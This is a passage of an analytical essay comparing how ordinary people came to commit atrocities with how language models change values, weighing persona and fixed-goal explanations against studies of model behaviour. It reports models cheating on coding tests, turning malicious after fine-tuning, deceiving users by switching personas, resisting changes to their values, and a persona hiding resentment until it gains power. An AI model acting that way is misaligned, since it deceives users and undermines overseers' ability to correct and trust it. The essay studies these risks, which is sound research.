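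A quick return to peaceful conduct shows that people who had killed could still live by ordinary rules, but not that they had valued their victims' lives all along. A man who had killed against his conscience would go home and live peacefully, and so would a man who had never cared about the victims and did whatever those around him expected, both during the war and after it. The slow change in German attitudes suggests that many Germans remained hostile even after they returned to peaceful conduct.

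Voluntary acts would be better evidence of what these people valued. A perpetrator who confessed when no one suspected him, for example, would risk prison for his conscience. Very few perpetrators in West Germany did this. Many Rwandans confessed, but they were usually already in prison, and the law offered shorter sentences to those who confessed.

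## Whether values are personas or fixed goals

The boldest form of the comparison is a claim about how people and models hold values. It rests on an inference in four steps:

1. Ordinary people can come to commit or approve grave harm within days.
2. Language models can turn malicious after a little narrow training, an assigned role or a change of framing.
3. The best explanation of such a fast change is that an agent's values belong to a persona suited to its context, so a new context brings a new persona with other values.
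4. Therefore neither people nor models hold many fixed goals.

The first two steps are true with some qualifications, since the men of Battalion 101 had lived under Nazi rule for nine years and some models barely change. The third is much more doubtful, because at least four other things could cause a fast change:

- The agent keeps its values but changes its beliefs, for example about whether the neighbours are helping an invading army.
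- Fear or reward outweighs a value that the agent still holds.
- The agent never held the value, and followed a norm only because others did.
- Something damages the agent's ability to act on its values, as drink or exhaustion can in people.

Any of these can happen as quickly as a change of persona. A radio announcement can change a belief in a minute, and a threat can frighten someone even faster, so speed alone is no reason to prefer the persona explanation.

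A fixed goal can also produce a sudden change in conduct. Suppose a man in Shyanda always wants to stay on good terms with whoever holds power. He guards his Tutsi neighbours while officials in the burgomaster's office seem to want peace, and hunts them once those officials back the attackers.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what else one should expect to see. The last two rows of the table give the evidence so far.

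| | Private dissent | Distress while complying | Spread to unrelated conduct | Return when pressure lifts | Protection of values from change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New persona | Little while it lasts | Little | Wide, in line with the new character | Quick, once the old context returns | Only of the current persona's values |
| New beliefs | Little | Perhaps regret | Only where the belief matters | None until the belief changes | Yes |
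| Fear or reward | Common | Common | Little | Immediate | Yes |
| Norm never internalised | Little | Little | To any rule that others drop | Quick, once others go back | No |
| Damaged machinery | Erratic | Erratic | Wide, including harmless mistakes | Only after repair | Erratic |
| Found in people | Some, mostly from later testimony | Often at first, then less | Mostly limited to the same victims | Conduct quickly, attitudes slowly | Little evidence either way |
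| Found in models | Sometimes, in written reasoning | Some expressions of it, which nobody has counted | Wide but uneven after fine-tuning | At once for a prompt, only with more training after fine-tuning | In some models |

Different explanations seem to fit different perpetrators. Fear or reward fits the policemen who slipped away from the firing squads and the Rwandans who joined in to avoid a fine or worse, but not the policemen who volunteered with no prospect of reward. New beliefs may explain some of the fear of the RPF. They do less to explain the massacre at Józefów, because the village's children could not have been responsible for the bombing of Germany, whatever the policemen believed about it.

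Shyanda looks most like a case where many villagers had never internalised the norm, since they changed sides within days of learning whom the authorities would support. However, preference falsification, where people hide their real preferences under social pressure, would look much the same to an observer.

The persona explanation fits the human evidence worst on whether cruelty in one setting spreads to others. If a man who shot villagers had become a different character, we would expect him to treat his comrades and family differently too, and there is little record of that. Lifton's account of a second self in doctors at Auschwitz is the best human evidence for personas, though even those doctors apparently still cared about being good.

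Personas describe models much better than fixed goals do, at least when someone assigns a role. Qwen claimed to come from São Paulo when researchers pushed it away from the Assistant persona, and in another test it returned to the Assistant's range after a few ordinary questions. Cheating on impossible coding tests looks more like a change of belief, since one sentence about what the grader would accept made many agents cheat. Persona-model collapse may account for some of the odd answers models give after fine-tuning. If a model keeps pressing a shock button because its context is full of button presses, we may not need values to explain its behavior.

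### Situationism and its critics

Situationism is the view that circumstances explain moral conduct better than stable character traits do. Gilbert Harman and John Doris brought it from psychology into philosophy around 2000, mainly to argue against Aristotelian theories of virtue.

In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, Doris calls the view he opposes globalism and divides it into three claims:

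1. **Consistency.** People reliably show their traits across very different situations, including ones that make it hard.
2. **Stability.** People reliably show their traits each time a similar situation recurs.
3. **Evaluative integration.** Someone with one good trait is likely to have other good traits, and someone with one bad trait is likely to have other bad ones.

Doris rejects the first and third claims but accepts a version of the second. He thinks people have "local" traits, so narrow that someone may always help in one situation and never in another that looks much the same. By his standard, an honest person doesn't have to act honestly every time, but must do so with a probability well above chance, including in at least some situations where many people would not.

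Some of his evidence goes back to 1928, when Hartshorne and May's large study of schoolchildren reported little consistency in honesty, even between quite similar situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes later experiments that Harman and Doris relied on. In one, 88 per cent of people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had found nothing. Attempts to replicate this result have run into problems. In another, volunteers heard a crash and a woman crying out in the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise.

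Harman and Doris also used Milgram's results to argue that most people lack compassion as a global trait. They reasoned that a compassionate person would not be so influenced by finding a coin, or so willing to disregard a man's screams. Doris allowed that a few people might have the trait.

This conclusion seems to support the claim that people have few fixed goals, but it fits poorly with the claim that their values come in personas. A persona's traits go together, and Doris denies that people's traits usually do. When a model trained on insecure code also recommends hiring a hitman, one bad trait has led to others, which gives the misaligned model a more unified character than Doris would ascribe to most people.

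Critics have attacked both the evidence and what Harman and Doris concluded from it. In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the data but argues that the experiments were inadequate tests of anyone's character. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also more favourable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2019 analysis by Philpot and colleagues of 219 CCTV recordings of public aggression, in which at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of cases. The rate for individuals was lower, with an average of 16 people present and about four intervening.

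The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued in 2005 that fear of embarrassment explains much of the failure to help. If they are right, the silent volunteer still cared about the woman next door but feared looking foolish. Others suggest that obedience or trust, which are often virtues, outweighed compassion in these experiments.

Defenders of Aristotle most often reply that he never expected virtue to be common. This is consistent with how few people in occupied Europe helped rescue Jews. In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, Rachana Kamtekar argues that the experiments test isolated traits, whereas Aristotle's followers explain conduct by a person's whole set of desires, beliefs and aims. Conduct that looks inconsistent to an experimenter may make sense given the person's own priorities.

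Mischel and Shoda (1995) replied in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that a stable personality should produce behaviour that varies between situations. They assume that people differ in which beliefs, feelings and goals come to mind most easily, and in how these affect one another. A situation activates some of them, those activate others, and the person acts. Over time, the person's behaviour shows a stable if-then pattern, such as "if another child teases him, he runs away".

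Mischel and his colleagues looked for such patterns at a summer camp by recording how children behaved when another child teased or approached them and when an adult warned them. The invented figures below show how often two children respond aggressively.

| | Teased by a child | Approached by a child | Warned by an adult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Ben | 10% | 20% | 60% | 30% |

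If Anna and Ben each keep their own pattern of behaviour week after week, each has a stable character, which shows in how their behaviour varies with the situation. Mischel and Shoda write that behaviour will change with the situation "even if the personality system were to remain entirely unchanged". A researcher who looked only at the averages would find no difference between the two children, and one who followed Anna for a day might think that her behaviour depended entirely on her circumstances.

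A policeman who shot people in front of his comrades and spared a child when alone could therefore have had the same personality throughout. Browning's evidence gives this some support, because the battalion's volunteers and refusers faced similar situations but differed in fairly lasting ways.

None of this shows that most people are virtuous. An if-then pattern can be narrow or immoral, and Doris could accept nearly all of the theory. The theory can also end up explaining nothing, because some if-then statement will fit anything a person has already done. To avoid this, researchers have to observe the same person in the same situations many times. Historians can't do that with a man who was at Józefów once, but researchers can easily do it with a model. The version of GPT-4o that gave harmful answers only when a conversation mentioned the sea showed one such pattern.

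### Whether the Assistant is the only agent

Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in a chatbot, where agency roughly means having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. On the operating system view it is, but on the masked shoggoth view the network has its own aims and might abandon the Assistant in an extreme situation.

Which view is right affects what we can learn from a change of persona. Under the operating system view, replacing the persona replaces all of the system's aims. Under the shoggoth view, the network could keep one fixed goal through every change of persona, so no number of such changes would be evidence against that goal's existence.

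On an intermediate view, post-training teaches the network a simple way of choosing among personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows the news up to 2025, and Bob, who knows it only up to 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. If it switches, neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know, but the system still deceives the user in a way that someone who examined only the characters' values would miss.

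They give two reasons to think the Assistant accounts for most of a chatbot's agency. First, post-training may mainly bring out abilities the network already has. Second, adapting a character should be easier than creating a new kind of agent, because pre-training has already taught the network to simulate people pursuing all sorts of goals. They acknowledge that agency can develop without personas, since networks have learned to play chess and Go extremely well without human games to copy.

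In one experiment, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if an imaginary coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It also favoured the result that led to the preferred task across 50 versions of the message, including ones in which that result was tails. The base model typically gave each result a probability of about one half.

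The network was writing the user's words at that point, not the Assistant's. This is evidence against a strict view that the Assistant's preferences affect only what the Assistant says, but it doesn't show who holds them. The network may have acquired the same preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. Or the network may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

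Other evidence counts against a strong shoggoth view. Outside the usual chat format, Claude models mostly behave like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that format, the model continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. We might expect a network with strong aims of its own to pursue them there too, unless it was hiding them.

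Researchers have also found that some models resist changes to their values, as an agent with fixed goals would, but those goals could still belong to the Assistant persona.

As companies train models on longer tasks, the models may develop a more stable identity. In a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, one reader argues that a model which repeatedly sees the results of its own actions will develop a self-model and some agency. It could still play any character but would have one central "I", which would make it more like a person. If that is right, experiments on older models may overstate how easily current ones change character.

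### How coherent a model's preferences are

An agent with fixed goals should rank outcomes fairly consistently. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models do, and that more capable models are more consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, gave models a harder test of this consistency.

They built 100 "ladders", each consisting of seven versions of one outcome, with every rung more desirable in some respect than the one below. Models chose between each rung and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of trials in which a model chose each rung over a particular statement, a coherent model should satisfy

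p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model fails if it chooses the fourth rung 50 per cent of the time and the fifth 48 per cent, because the fifth offers more of the same good thing.

The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. Individual rates ranged from 10.1 per cent for GLM-4.5, a base model, to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could rank the rungs within a ladder, choosing the higher of two 97.3 per cent of the time, but they did not consistently keep to that order when comparing the rungs with something else.

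Size made no clear difference. In the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized Mini model did better than the larger standard one. Switching on reasoning raised the scores of all three models in that family, with the smallest going from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. But it lowered the score of GLM-4.5's chat version from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent, so reasoning doesn't always make preferences more coherent.

One small dip makes a model fail the test, but a model that treats all seven rungs alike passes. Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little from rung to rung. With reasoning on, only 58 per cent of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest figure for any configuration. Some of its high score may therefore come from treating different rungs alike.

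Models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom, and most coherent about the survival of life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training text. Under a persona explanation, different comparisons bring out different characters, each with fairly consistent preferences. Researchers could test this by assigning a model one persona and repeating the experiment. If its choices became much more coherent, the original inconsistency probably came from mixing characters.

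The results are evidence against a single fixed goal that governs all of a model's choices, although the models clearly have preferences of some kind. People also make inconsistent choices in experiments, so the results don't distinguish models from people.

Irrelevant details can affect models' moral choices too. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in four models. They placed a short story about something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic or a bad smell, before a moral choice that happened later. They then measured the probability that the model would follow a common moral rule:

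P(follows the rule) / [P(follows the rule) + P(breaks the rule)]

In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama 3.2 3B. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it in that model, so much of the drop probably came from adding any text at all. Compared with neutral stories, the largest average effect of unpleasant stories was just over 10 points.

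Three of the four models were very small, and all four had to answer these questions without reasoning first. GPT-4.1, the only large one, mostly showed no reliable effect when judging other people's conduct. Llama's drop looks more like confusion than a change of values, since it did worse even after a story about a pleasant picnic.

### Objections to the analogy

Even if people and models changed in exactly the same way, the likeness might be poor evidence that they share a weakness, because a model could have learned to imitate perpetrators from human writing. In terms of probability:

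P(likeness | shared weakness) ≈ P(likeness | imitation)

When these are about equal, seeing the likeness gives no reason to favour a shared weakness over imitation.

There is good evidence that training a model on descriptions of behavior can change how it behaves. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text, and the resulting assistant behaved worse. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of German responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German.

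Defenders of the comparison can reply that imitation is itself a mechanism that helps predict what models do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies malicious personas, argues that models have absorbed human traits and ways of thinking from text, so for now, what people know about one another is a useful guide to models. If cruelty and contempt usually go together in human writing, a model trained to be cruel may well become contemptuous too, even if it feels nothing.

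This reply justifies using human history to guess what a model might do, but not to work out how to stop it. A man who shot villagers because he feared his comrades' contempt might have stopped if they had left. A model that imitates him has no such fear, so taking the comrades out of its situation may not change what it does.

Guesses about models based on how people behave can also be wrong. An ally who gave the right answer greatly reduced conformity in Asch's volunteers but not in models. Marks and colleagues also describe Claude Haiku 4.5 telling a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then immediately saying it was correct. They think the network was portraying a helpful character badly, but we wouldn't have predicted the mistake from what we know about people.

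To test whether a model that gives way to orders and majorities is only imitating people, researchers could train one on text without accounts of atrocities or of experiments like Milgram's. If it still gave way, that would be better evidence that models and humans share a weakness. But it would be very difficult to remove all descriptions of people giving in to pressure, because ordinary novels and news reports contain them too.

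Fine-tuning also differs from what the policemen experienced, since they had to make sense of what they had done and live with others who knew about it. Prompting is a closer parallel to human experience, and it has something in common with fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that the same persona vectors were involved whether a prompt or training brought out a trait. But this finding connects two ways of changing a model, and doesn't show that either is much like how a person becomes a killer.

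A third objection is that models face no comparable danger or gain, such as a fine of 21,000 francs or a neighbour's cows. Reinforcement learning does reward a model, but the reward changes its parameters before anyone uses the model. The threat of shutdown made almost no difference in the shock experiment, though that was a weak test. If fear and greed play little part in what models do, the persona explanation is more plausible for them, but they resemble people less in this respect.

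### Whether personas would last in more capable systems

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay, accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true of today's chatbots. It argues that even a good, human-like Assistant would not stay human-like as it became an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than any person.

Pre-training text contains no examples of a real superintelligence, so as a model became far more capable, the network would have to extrapolate how the Assistant would judge things nobody had written about or perhaps even imagined. People who became much more intelligent would also have to extend their values to new things, but they would do it through reflection and feedback from their senses and feelings. A model would do it through whatever training made it more capable, such as reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics.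 According to the essay, these different processes would lead to different values, which would be fatal for the future. The claim that the difference would be fatal relies on Yudkowsky's thesis that small errors in values are disastrous.

One reader replied that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either. The problem may therefore apply to any method of making a mind much more capable, so the essay needs to explain why the human route would be safer. Another reader expected motives strengthened by post-training to persist as a model improved, and worried more about a persona that had faked virtue or hidden its resentment and would act on its real motives once it had enough power.

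The second reply is plausible for gradual improvements, but we can't tell from current models whether it would hold for a superintelligence. Marks and colleagues think much more post-training could give a network aims that belong to no persona, though they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also point out that new models learn from text about earlier ones, so a shared idea of what an AI assistant is like may build up and help keep later assistants similar.

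More capable systems might also rely less on personas and more on fixed goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a perfectly rational agent's goals, beliefs and way of making decisions would determine everything it did, which would leave little for a persona to explain. The GPT-5.4 results are slight evidence against a steady trend in that direction, because the largest model in the family was not the most coherent. But those three models differ far less from one another than any of them would from a superintelligence.
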